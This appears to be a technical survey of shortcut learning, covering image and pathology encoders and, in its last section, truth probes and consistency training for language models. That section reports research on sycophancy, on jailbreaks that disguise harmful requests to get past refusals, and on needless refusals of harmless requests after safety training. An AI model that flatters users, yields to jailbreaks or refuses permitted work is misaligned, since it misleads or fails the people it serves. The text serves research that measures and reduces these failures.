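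Making an encoder less sensitive to metadata can help it with unfamiliar images. The augmentations raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4% to 30.0%. The linear layer improved many released encoders' results on such tests, but sometimes worsened those of encoders that were already less sensitive, such as DINOv2. Metadata traces can also be useful, since the networks trained with strong compression correlations were better at detecting AI-generated images.

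The result of a metadata audit depends on which layer is probed. In the ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, a probe's accuracy rose through the first three of five blocks and then fell. An encoder may therefore pass the test at its final output but still have strong metadata traces in its middle layers, which many segmentation systems use.

### Accuracy in the worst subgroup

The third kind of audit divides the test images into groups and reports accuracy on the worst-performing group. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Each combination of bird type and background forms one of four groups, and a classifier that relies on the background will fail on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

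Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, use the augmentation graph to explain how such a shortcut can arise without labels. They compare spurious connectivity, the average edge weight between images that share a background but show different classes of bird, with invariant connectivity, the average edge weight between images that show the same class on different backgrounds. If an augmentation blurs the difference between classes more often than it changes the background, spurious connectivity is higher than invariant connectivity.

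The earlier shape-and-colour example works the same way if shape is the class and colour is the misleading feature. When colour rarely flips, views that share only their colour have a stronger link (0.093) than views that share only their shape (0.018). The gap between the eigenvalues of colour and shape is twice the gap between these links, so the feature with the stronger link ranks higher. Hamidieh and colleagues argue that a linear classifier will then tend to rely on the misleading feature, even if all four groups are the same size. But an encoder with three outputs keeps both features in this example, and a classifier trained on balanced groups could still use shape. High spurious connectivity is a warning sign, especially when the encoder has few outputs or the classifier's training data contain the same correlation.

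To estimate connectivity, the researchers trained a linear classifier on CLIP's representations to tell two groups apart, then measured its error on augmented images.

| Dataset | Class | Misleading feature | Spurious connectivity (% error) | Invariant connectivity (% error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 10.4 | 3.7 |
| Coloured MNIST | Digit group | Digit colour | 31.6 | 8.3 |
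| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 16.3 | 13.6 |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Land or water | 25.3 | 11.2 |

Spurious connectivity was higher on all four datasets, but the error includes mistakes the classifier would make without any augmentation. Telling two kinds of bird apart may be harder for CLIP than telling land from water. Measuring the error on unaltered images too would show how much the augmentations add to it.

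### Building one view inside the network

Making the groups equal in size before pretraining does not consistently help, which suggests that unequal group sizes are not the whole problem. When Hamidieh and colleagues repeated images from the smaller groups, worst-group accuracy rose by 4.1 points on CelebA but fell by 19.4 points on a version of CIFAR-10 with coloured lines added as the misleading feature. Removing images from the larger groups gave similarly mixed results.

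Hamidieh and colleagues' own method, LateTVG, changes the network instead of the image. It makes two ordinary augmented views, then passes one through the encoder and the other through a copy of the encoder in which the smallest weights in the last layers are set to zero. Training pulls the two outputs together, and the copy is updated as the encoder changes. They expect this pruning to harm the representations of rare groups most, so that training emphasizes those groups more. The method doesn't require knowing the groups.

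They tested it on five datasets, training a linear probe on balanced groups each time. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for ordinary training, then for LateTVG.

| Dataset | SimCLR | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 45.5 → 59.3 | 42.3 → 79.6 |
| CIFAR-10 with coloured lines | 36.5 → 40.4 | 43.4 → 61.4 |
| Waterbirds | 43.8 → 55.4 | 48.3 → 56.3 |
| CelebA | 76.7 → 82.2 | 77.5 → 83.1 |
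| Coloured MNIST | 81.7 → 83.8 | 80.7 → 83.1 |

Worst-group accuracy improved in every case, but not all of the low starting scores are due to shortcuts. In one set of SimSiam runs on Waterbirds, average accuracy was 50–52%, about the same as guessing between two types of bird, so that encoder had learned little about birds in any group. The researchers also left colour jitter out of the augmentations, although colour is the misleading feature in two of the datasets, so the standard augmentations might have removed some of the problem. The table reports the best settings for each method, which may favour LateTVG because it has extra settings to tune.

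Results were less favourable on 15 difficult ImageNet classes. Hamidieh and colleagues greyed out the object in each photograph, so that a classifier could succeed only by using other clues. The heaviest pruning lowered accuracy on these images from 61.6% to 50.7%, which suggests less reliance on the background. But accuracy on the intact photographs fell by about the same amount, from 79.5% to 68.4%. Lighter pruning lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points on intact photographs and by 2.1 points when the object was grey.

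The main limitation of a worst-group audit is that someone has to define the groups. It also needs enough images in each group. If a classifier is 80% accurate in each of four groups, with 25 test images per group, chance will make the lowest score about 72% on average, so an encoder with no shortcut would appear to have a weak group.

### An order for running the audits

It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least new data:

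1. Split the accuracy of a simple classifier by everything already on record, such as source, camera and date. This would have exposed the COVID-19 classifier's problem.
2. Recompress and resize the test images, then compare positives-same with negatives-same. This needs class labels but no camera records.
3. Run BiLRP on pairs of images from the same class, including some from the groups with the worst results, and list any irrelevant regions that keep appearing.
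4. Add each suspected feature to test images, or remove it, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with the logo. This shows whether the feature changes predictions.
5. Treat each confirmed feature as a new way of grouping the images, collect more examples of the rare combinations, and measure worst-group accuracy again.

The fifth step is often the hardest. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of correcting image classifiers when data were scarce and the misleading correlation was very strong. Many of the methods needed group labels, which are often impractical to produce by hand. An automated tool that finds groups by clustering explanations struggled when the features were complex or the groups very unequal. The validation sets also had too few images from the rare groups to choose reliably between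 models. The study tested supervised classifiers, but auditing a self-supervised encoder also requires images from rare groups.

A clean result applies only to the features, layer and images tested, and it doesn't guarantee that the next classifier will avoid shortcuts. With both of Stojnić and colleagues' remedies, compression changed nearest-neighbour accuracy by only 0.3 points, yet a probe could still identify the compression setting 24.7% of the time, against 17% for guessing. If most of the positive cases in a new task came from one source with its own compression, a classifier trained on them could learn to use the remaining compression signal. The first and last steps are worth repeating for every classifier built on the encoder, and whenever the cameras or the resizing software change. Even then, good results for every hospital in the test set are weak evidence about a hospital whose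 scanner is new to the encoder.

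## Removing hospital and scanner traces from pathology encoders

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining slides of thinly sliced tissue under a microscope. Many hospitals now scan these slides, and several companies and universities have trained large encoders on the scans, mostly with DINOv2. A hospital can then train a small classifier on an encoder's representations to detect tumours or predict mutations. But the representations also contain information about which hospital a slide came from, and a classifier can use that as a shortcut.

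### Why two crops of one slide share these traces

Unstained tissue is almost transparent, so laboratories dye it, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other structures pink. The exact colours depend on the laboratory's dyes and procedure. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) show tiles (small squares cut from a slide) from two Dutch hospitals in Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides from breast-cancer patients. One hospital's tiles are markedly more purple. Scanners also differ in colour and sharpness (*Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, 2021), so two laboratories with identical stains can still produce different images.

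A laboratory normally stains and scans a slide once, so any two crops of the scan share the same stain and scanner traces. If a SimCLR batch of 4,096 images came equally from 34 hospitals, knowing the hospital would supply about 5 of the 12 bits needed to match two views of the same image. These traces can also help DINOv2, which trains crops of the same image to agree. Changing each crop's colours independently disguises the stain but leaves most of the difference in sharpness between scanners.

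In *Learning Representations with Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for Histopathology Applications*, Stacke, Unger and colleagues (2021) saw signs of such a shortcut when they trained SimCLR on lymph-node and skin tiles. The loss kept falling for 200 epochs, but accuracy at classifying tissue barely changed after the first 10. They concluded that the encoder was matching views by irrelevant features, though the experiment doesn't show which ones. Compared with a basic set of flips, rotations, colour jitter and very mild crops, SimCLR's crops and blur raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on lymph nodes and 1.3 on skin. Stronger crops without blur added 3.9 points on lymph nodes, while distorting and shuffling parts of the tile added 3.8 on skin.

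### How a diagnosis comes to depend on the hospital

Like Kauffmann and colleagues' COVID-19 classifier, a tumour classifier can go wrong by using the source of an image as a clue. If a general hospital supplies mostly benign slides, for example, the classifier may treat that hospital's stain as evidence against cancer and miss a cancer there.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public encoders on 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types from five medical centres. A linear classifier identified the centre with 93–99% accuracy, depending on the encoder, but the cancer type with only 69–83%.

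They also examined the mistakes of a nearest-neighbour classifier, checking which centre the neighbours with the wrongly predicted cancer type came from. If the centre had no influence, about one in five of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified tile. With the Phikon-v2 encoder, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

PathoROB, a benchmark published in 2026, extends these tests to 20 encoders, 28 tissue classes and 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, which developed it with the company Aignostics, reports that the hospital could be identified from every encoder's representations with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it had learned to associate the tile's hospital with healthy tissue.

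Grisi and colleagues used PathoROB's procedure to test how hospital traces affect classifiers. They trained linear probes on sets with increasing correlation between hospital and diagnosis, starting from zero, while keeping the number of tiles from each hospital and each class fixed. They then tested the probes on balanced sets. The more an encoder grouped tiles by hospital rather than by tissue, the more accuracy its probes lost, with rank correlations of 0.88–0.93 on three datasets. Measuring this grouping in the frozen representations can therefore reveal the risk before anyone trains a diagnostic classifier.

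### The robustness index

PathoROB's main score, the robustness index, measures whether tissue or hospital has more influence on which tiles are close together. For each tile, it looks at the $k$ nearest neighbours from other slides and counts two kinds:

- $SO$ is the number with the same tissue class but from another hospital.
- $OS$ is the number with another tissue class but from the same hospital.

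It adds up the counts over all tiles and computes

$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

Neighbours that match the tile in both tissue class and hospital, or in neither, don't count, because they don't show which of the two mattered more. If 47 of 100 counted neighbours share only the tile's tissue class and the other 53 share only its hospital, the index is $47/100 = 0.47$, where a perfect score is 1.

Phikon-v2's score averages 0.47 but varies widely between datasets. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, measured 0.62 on tumours from a US cancer archive, 0.77 on oesophageal tissue and only 0.02 on Camelyon. The Camelyon score means that about 98 of every 100 counted neighbours came from the same hospital but showed the wrong class of tissue.

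Scores from De Jong and colleagues' earlier version of the index aren't comparable with PathoROB's. The earlier version divides the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre, so it can exceed 1. Only one encoder, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2.

PathoROB's index also leaves out many tiles. The benchmark sets $k$ to a value that works well for classifying tissue, but most of the nearest neighbours then match the tile in both tissue and hospital, and the index ignores those neighbours. On Camelyon, where $k$ is 11, Grisi and colleagues found that only 10–46% of tiles had at least one neighbour that counted, depending on the encoder, so two encoders' scores can be based on different tiles.

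Their alternative, CRoMa, searches outward from each tile until it finds five neighbours of each kind. With $d_{SO}$ and $d_{OS}$ for the average distances to the two kinds, the tile's score is

$$\frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

If the same-tissue neighbours are at an average distance of 0.2 and the same-hospital ones at 0.3, the CRoMa score is $(0.3 - 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2$. A negative score means the hospital matters more than the tissue. Virchow2 tied for the highest median score on Camelyon, at 0.20, but 12.9% of its tiles scored zero or below. CRoMa ranks encoders in nearly the same order as the robustness index, so its main advantage is showing which tiles are at risk.

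Grisi and colleagues also tested a DINOv2 encoder trained on ordinary photographs. Its robustness index on Camelyon was 0.56, higher than those of 12 of the 20 pathology encoders, although it was the least accurate at telling tumour from normal tissue. Training on slides may therefore strengthen hospital traces as well as improve tissue recognition, though the encoders differ in too many ways to be sure.

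### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stain augmentation | Changes the stain colours at random during training | Misses differences in optics and compression, and may remove useful colour |
| Stain normalisation | Recolours every image to match a reference | The same |
| Correcting frozen representations | Adjusts the encoder's output | Disease and hospital can be hard to separate |
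| Training on matched scans | Teaches the encoder to match the same tissue across stains and scanners | Needs tissue that someone has stained and scanned in several ways |

Stain augmentation imitates real variation between laboratories, so it would pass the measurement test that Kazimi and Sandfeld proposed for scientific images. It can also help after pretraining. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) added a small set of trainable weights to existing encoders and trained those weights with strong augmentations. The representations then showed fewer signs of which dataset an image came from. However, Stacke and colleagues note that colour may be irrelevant for finding tumours in H&E slides but important for scoring stains that mark particular proteins.

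Stain normalisation, which recolours images, and batch correction, which adjusts representations to remove differences between hospitals, reduce the problem without retraining the encoder. But according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the PathoROB study still found drops in performance between hospitals after combining the two. De Jong and colleagues suggest this is because hospitals treat different patients, so the directions in a representation that encode the hospital probably overlap with those that encode disease. The same concern applies to the linear layer that Stojnić and colleagues used against compression and camera traces.

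*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) estimates how a scanner has shifted one region's representation from other regions of the same slide, then corrects for that shift. The method learns from tissue scanned on several machines but afterwards needs only one scan. It reduced the average distance between representations of the same tissue from different scanners by 16.3–38.5%, so most of the difference remained.

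*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that several encoders generalised better to new stains and scanners when the training set for the final classifier included a small number of slides with varied staining.

Matched scans can also supply the training pairs for a contrastive loss. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli et al., 2025) introduced ScanGen, which pulls together scans of one specimen from different scanners and pushes apart different specimens from the same scanner. With ScanGen, predictions of a lung-cancer mutation generalised better across scanners. But it trains only a small network between the frozen encoder and the classifier, so a hospital would have to repeat the training for each new task.

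### How SPECTRA uses matched scans

SPECTRA, described in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), changes the encoder itself and needs no diagnostic labels. It uses PLISM, a public dataset made from thin sections of a block containing 46 types of human tissue. Its creators stained the sections in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners. This gives 91 combinations of stain and scanner, called acquisition conditions, with 16,278 matching locations in each.

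Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose two conditions and 900 locations at random, which gives 1,800 tiles.
2. Take one tile from the first condition and compare it with all 900 tiles from the second.
3. Use InfoNCE to reward picking the tile from the same location. The other 899 are negatives.
4. Do this for every tile, in both directions.

All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so neither can identify the match. A simplified calculation shows why the encoder also benefits from discarding the trace. Suppose its output has two parts, one for tissue ($t$) and one for the acquisition condition ($a$), and that the condition accounts for a fifth of the squared length. If $t$ and $a$ each have length 1, the similarity between a tile and a candidate is

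$$0.8\,(t \cdot t') + 0.2\,(a \cdot a')$$

The second term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out of InfoNCE's fraction. In the first term, keeping the trace makes differences between tissues count for only 80% as much as they could, so the encoder can lower its loss by using the whole output for tissue. But with two crops of one slide, the second term is usually larger for the true match, so keeping the trace helps lower the loss.

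SPECTRA freezes the original encoder and trains small additions called LoRA adapters, which have less than 5% as many weights as the encoder. It applies the loss to the encoder's summary of the tile and to its pooled patch outputs, each through its own projection head. The best versions came after only 100–200 training steps.

The method also weights negatives from the same tissue type differently in the two losses, but this seems to contribute little. In tests on five encoders, the weighting noticeably raised the robustness index for only one, and it lowered classification scores in 14 of 15 comparisons.

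### Results for seven encoders

The SPECTRA paper reports results for seven encoders. To test new conditions, it left two scanners and three stains out of training. The retrieval columns show how often the encoder found the same location among 256 candidates when the scanner or stain changed. The last column gives the average area under the curve (AUC) across 38 tasks, such as predicting mutations and tumour grade. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

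| Encoder | Robustness index | Retrieval across scanners (%) | Retrieval across stains (%) | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 85.8 → 99.5 | 69.6 → 89.7 | 0.649 → 0.687 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.908 | 75.2 → 99.1 | 56.0 → 88.3 | 0.664 → 0.690 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 85.4 → 99.1 | 69.6 → 90.3 | 0.679 → 0.688 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 → 0.906 | 97.8 → 99.5 | 83.0 → 91.5 | 0.673 → 0.690 |
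| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 93.9 → 99.7 | 76.1 → 91.3 | 0.675 → 0.698 |
| Virchow | 0.815 → 0.890 | 75.8 → 99.7 | 59.7 → 93.1 | 0.661 → 0.684 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 → 0.888 | 86.8 → 99.5 | 68.2 → 91.2 | 0.660 → 0.678 |

Every encoder improved on all four measures. Phikon-v2 gained most in robustness, largely because its score on Camelyon rose from 0.023 to 0.775. Average accuracy at predicting gene activity from tissue images also rose for every encoder, though Virchow's gain was within the variation between runs.

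The robustness gains are probably real but slightly inflated, because the researchers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. This could matter for Virchow2's gain of only 0.048, but it is unlikely to explain Phikon-v2's gain of 0.366. The AUC and gene-activity results are better evidence that the encoders became more useful, because the researchers didn't use them to decide when to stop.

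The retrieval test used new conditions, but its tissue locations were also in the training data. In 30 of the 73 scanner comparisons, both scanners were in the training set too, and only the stain was new. Retrieval across stains is harder partly because each stain needs its own tissue section, and neighbouring sections contain similar structures but not exactly the same cells. Treating these sections as a match could also train the encoder to ignore small but real biological differences.

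Filiot and colleagues got similar results with ten encoders, raising the average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2 clustered Camelyon tiles by scanner. Tiles from three hospitals with the same scanner model formed one cluster, and tiles from two hospitals with other scanners formed one cluster per hospital. After fine-tuning, the tiles clustered by tumour and normal tissue, although none of the five hospitals had supplied training data. But Filiot and colleagues don't disclose the training recipe, so other researchers can't check or repeat it. The recipe also worked less well on the original Phikon, which reached only 0.24 on Camelyon.

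### What got worse

SPECTRA made some encoders less well calibrated. If a classifier is well calibrated, then, for example, 80% of the cases it gives an 80% probability of cancer turn out to be cancer. The average calibration error rose for four of the seven encoders, and for three of them the rise exceeded the variation between runs. Most of the increase came from one small breast-tissue dataset. The largest single rise was on another dataset, where UNI2-h's error went from 8.4% to 23.4% even though its classification score improved. That dataset has only 132 test images, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

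Calibration matters because doctors may use a probability threshold to decide who needs further tests. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), cited in the SPECTRA paper, compared scans of the same slides from different machines. Changing the scanner shifted the predicted probabilities even when AUC stayed about the same. A patient could therefore cross the threshold because of the scanner, and a hospital that monitored only AUC would not notice.

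Accuracy also fell in 20 of 21 comparisons on a 32-class dataset drawn from the US cancer archive, by an average of 5 points. In that archive, the code for each contributing site belongs to a single cancer type, so an encoder that recognises sites can score well without recognising the cancer. The experiments can't show whether accuracy dropped because the encoders stopped using this shortcut or because they lost useful biological information. Testing on hospitals that each supplied every cancer type would help distinguish these explanations.

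These tests measured the consistency of representations and the performance of simple classifiers, not whether patients received more accurate diagnoses. All of SPECTRA's training images also came from one institution. Before using an adapted encoder, a hospital should rescan some of its own slides on each of its scanners and check whether changing scanners moves any patient's result across the threshold for treatment or further tests. It also needs slides with confirmed diagnoses, because a classifier can give the same wrong answer on every scanner.

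## Choosing paired prompts for truth probes and consistency training in language models

Two safety methods for language models use pairs of prompts much as image methods use augmented views. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) uses the pairs to find out what a model represents as true, and consistency training uses them to stop irrelevant details in a prompt from changing the model's response.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) freezes the language model and trains a small probe to give the two texts in a pair opposite answers. Consistency training trains the model to treat one prompt as it already treats the other, using its existing behaviour as a fixed target. Neither method is standard contrastive learning, and neither has negatives, so the theorems about contrastive losses don't carry over. The designer must still choose what differs within a pair and what stays the same, and training can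 use any feature that fits that pattern.

### A statement and its negation

Human ratings can teach a model to output falsehoods that the raters don't notice. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed CCS as a way to get answers from a model without labels and without relying on its output. It has four steps:

1. Write a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
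2. Run both texts through the model and record its activations (the numbers inside the network) at the end of each text.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns the activations into a probability that the text is true.

If the probe gives the "Yes" text probability $p^+$ and the "No" text $p^-$, the loss for one question is

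$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term of the loss pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and assigning 0 to both texts gives 1. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings and reported the better one.

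Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for their bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This clearly misled only one model. The accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so it may have been reacting to an unfamiliar prompt rather than imitating the errors.

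The pairs seem to matter more than the loss. The main direction of variation in the differences between paired activations, found with principal component analysis (PCA), gave 70.1% without any consistency requirement.

### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss without learning anything about truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, the probe can output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. Like Saunshi and colleagues' proof about shuffled images, this shows that bad solutions exist but not that training finds them, and a linear probe can't compute most of them.

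Experiments show that CCS training can find features unrelated to the intended label. Farquhar and colleagues asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of them identified the random word perfectly instead. A probe trained on labels still classified the reviews well, so the sentiment information was still present and this was a case of feature suppression.

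A more realistic version added an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice. The probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether her opinion and the final answer used the same word. In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice deliberately misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer for companies while staying accurate on other topics. PCA mostly gave the right answer in both cases.

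### Replies and later tests

It is surprising that a probe can find "Banana", because the word is content in the earlier sense, the same in both texts of a pair, and CCS looks for something that flips between them. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest this happens because models also represent combinations of features. Suppose that, along some direction, the "positive" and "negative" texts differ by 3 when the prompt ends in "Banana" and by 1 when it ends in "Shed". Subtracting the averages removes a difference of 2 from every pair, which leaves +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". A probe along that direction gives confident, opposite answers to the two texts in every pair, but which text gets which answer depends only on the word.

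Their remedy groups similar pairs and subtracts the averages within each group, which leaves zero for both words in the example. They group the pairs by the average of each pair's two activations, which should contain little information about which text is true. The table gives accuracy on film reviews with Mistral-7B, in per cent.

| Probe | Random words | Random words, grouped | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion, grouped |
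|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 77 | 56 | 77 |
| PCA | 51 | 81 | 68 | 69 |
| Trained on labels | 94 | – | 85 | – |

Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had, and couldn't reproduce the result about companies on three other models. But grouping didn't make the probes less sensitive to prompt wording, and it can't separate what the model represents as true from what the model represents a character as believing.

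Newer methods have the same weakness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA, prompting methods and probes trained on easier labelled tasks in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. When a character endorsed one of two solutions to a maths problem at random, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the loss depended on how prominent the feature was to the model. On politicians' statements, nearly every method tracked political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the model was asked about accuracy. Combining many probes helped only in some tests.

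The intended feature can also be too weak for an unsupervised method to detect. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels the model can predict from one another. The method did no better than guessing when a hidden rule defined the "better" poem as the one that mentioned the sun. A low loss on unlabelled pairs is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found truth. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure may go unnoticed where nobody can check the answers.

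### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training avoids part of this problem because it has a definite target. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used it against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They recorded GPT-3.5-Turbo's response to a question, including its reasoning, then added a remark suggesting an answer and fine-tuned the model to give the same response to the altered question. They chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to reject whatever the user suggested.

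They then tested the model on new tasks, with this cue and with eight others that training hadn't included. For most cues, the table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue favoured it, in percentage points. Two rows show percentages instead. The "Are you sure?" row shows how often the model changed a correct answer, and the row for the order of the options shows how often it changed its judgement when two options swapped places. The control is the same model fine-tuned on its own responses to plain questions.

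| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square beside an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and the average effect of the eight other cues fell by 37%. The control accounts for 12 points of that 37% reduction, so the pairs account for only about two thirds of it. When the pairs used one wording of the suggestion instead of many, the average reduction on the other cues was only 20%.

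Training didn't make the model less sensitive to the order of the options, perhaps because there is no text to ignore. It also didn't make answers more consistent when Chua and colleagues paraphrased the questions. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on tasks that required repeating a user's mistakes fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, apparently because the model had become more likely to ignore the user's words even when they mattered.

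### Matching outputs or activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this output-based training with a version that matches activations. The second version minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\left\|h_{t,l}(\text{altered prompt}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{plain prompt})\right\|^2$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at position $t$ and layer $l$, and $h^0$ comes from the model before training. The loss covers only the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share, because training on every position made the model behave erratically.

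Output training and activation training reduced sycophancy about equally but differed on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. After output training, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 5.7% of jailbreaks and answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. After activation training, it complied with 38.1% and answered 88.3%. Output training therefore protected much better against jailbreaks but probably caused more needless refusals, though the tests included fewer than 200 harmless requests.

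The choice of pairs may explain some of those refusals. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when plain and answered when disguised, so the training target for every disguised prompt was a refusal. Refusing anything that looks disguised would lower the loss just as well as recognising harm. They expect adding harmless requests would help, but left them out to compare the methods in isolation. The filtering was still necessary because consistency training copies whatever the model does with the plain prompt, including mistakes.

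Their sycophancy test has a similar gap. The users in the test suggested only wrong answers, so a model that rejected every suggestion would have scored well. Adding questions on which the user is right would show whether a model does this.

### Format, trigger words and length

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, built separate pairs for two shortcuts in safety training. The first shortcut is the chat template, the standard markers that surround a user's request. The researchers trained the model to give the same safe response whether or not it could attend to these markers. The second is trigger words such as "exploit", which appear in both harmful and harmless requests. The researchers masked each word of a harmful request to find which ones most affected the refusal, then had another model write harmless requests containing those words.

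They tried each remedy alone on a 7-billion-parameter model, with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning (RL). The template columns show how many percentage points of protection against harmful requests the model lost without the template.

| Added to safety training | Template loss, supervised | Needless refusals, supervised (%) | Template loss, RL | Needless refusals, RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
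| Nothing | 12.8 | 48.7 | 6.5 | 74.3 |
| Template pairs | 4.8 | 48.0 | 2.6 | 70.0 |
| Harmless requests with trigger words | 14.4 | 28.0 | 12.9 | 28.7 |
| Both | 3.6 | 33.7 | 3.6 | 31.0 |

Each remedy mainly reduced reliance on the feature it varied. Under RL, using the harmless requests alone doubled the model's dependence on the template, which suggests that closing one shortcut pushed training towards the other. Using both remedies lowered the supervised model's protection with the template in place from 90.2% to 86.1%.

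Reward models have a related problem, because they learn to score responses from pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. If the preferred response is usually longer, the pairs don't separate quality from length. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, kept the existing pairs and changed the loss to penalise correlations between the reward and measured features such as length and sycophancy. The correlations with length, tone and sycophancy fell almost to zero, and accuracy on one benchmark was 87.8%, against 87.0% for the best competing method. This helps when new pairs are expensive, but it covers only features that someone has named and can measure. The measured features also included helpfulness, which a reward model should presumably reward.

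### Listing what the pairs fail to separate

Before training, a designer should write down every feature that would satisfy the pairs as well as the intended one does. These examples come from the methods above:

| Pairs | Intended feature | Feature they fail to separate from it | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question answered "Yes" and "No" | Truth | A character's opinion | A separately drawn opinion in each text |
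| A question with and without a wrong suggestion | The merits of each answer | Disagreement with the user | Suggestions that are sometimes right |
| A harmful request, plain and disguised | Harm | The disguise | Harmless requests in the same disguise |
| A better, longer response and a worse, shorter one | Quality | Length | Pairs in which the better response is shorter |

In the first row, Alice's opinion was already random across questions, but it also has to vary within each pair, like a colour change drawn separately for each view. A probe that followed her opinion would then give inconsistent answers on about half the pairs. This works only for opinions the designer can edit, not for one the model infers from the rest of the prompt.

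The list of cues will be incomplete, so it helps to hold out at least one kind from training and test on it, as Chua and colleagues did. The test set also needs prompts where the cue is relevant, such as a user correctly pointing out a mistake, because a model that has learned to ignore too much will fail only on those.
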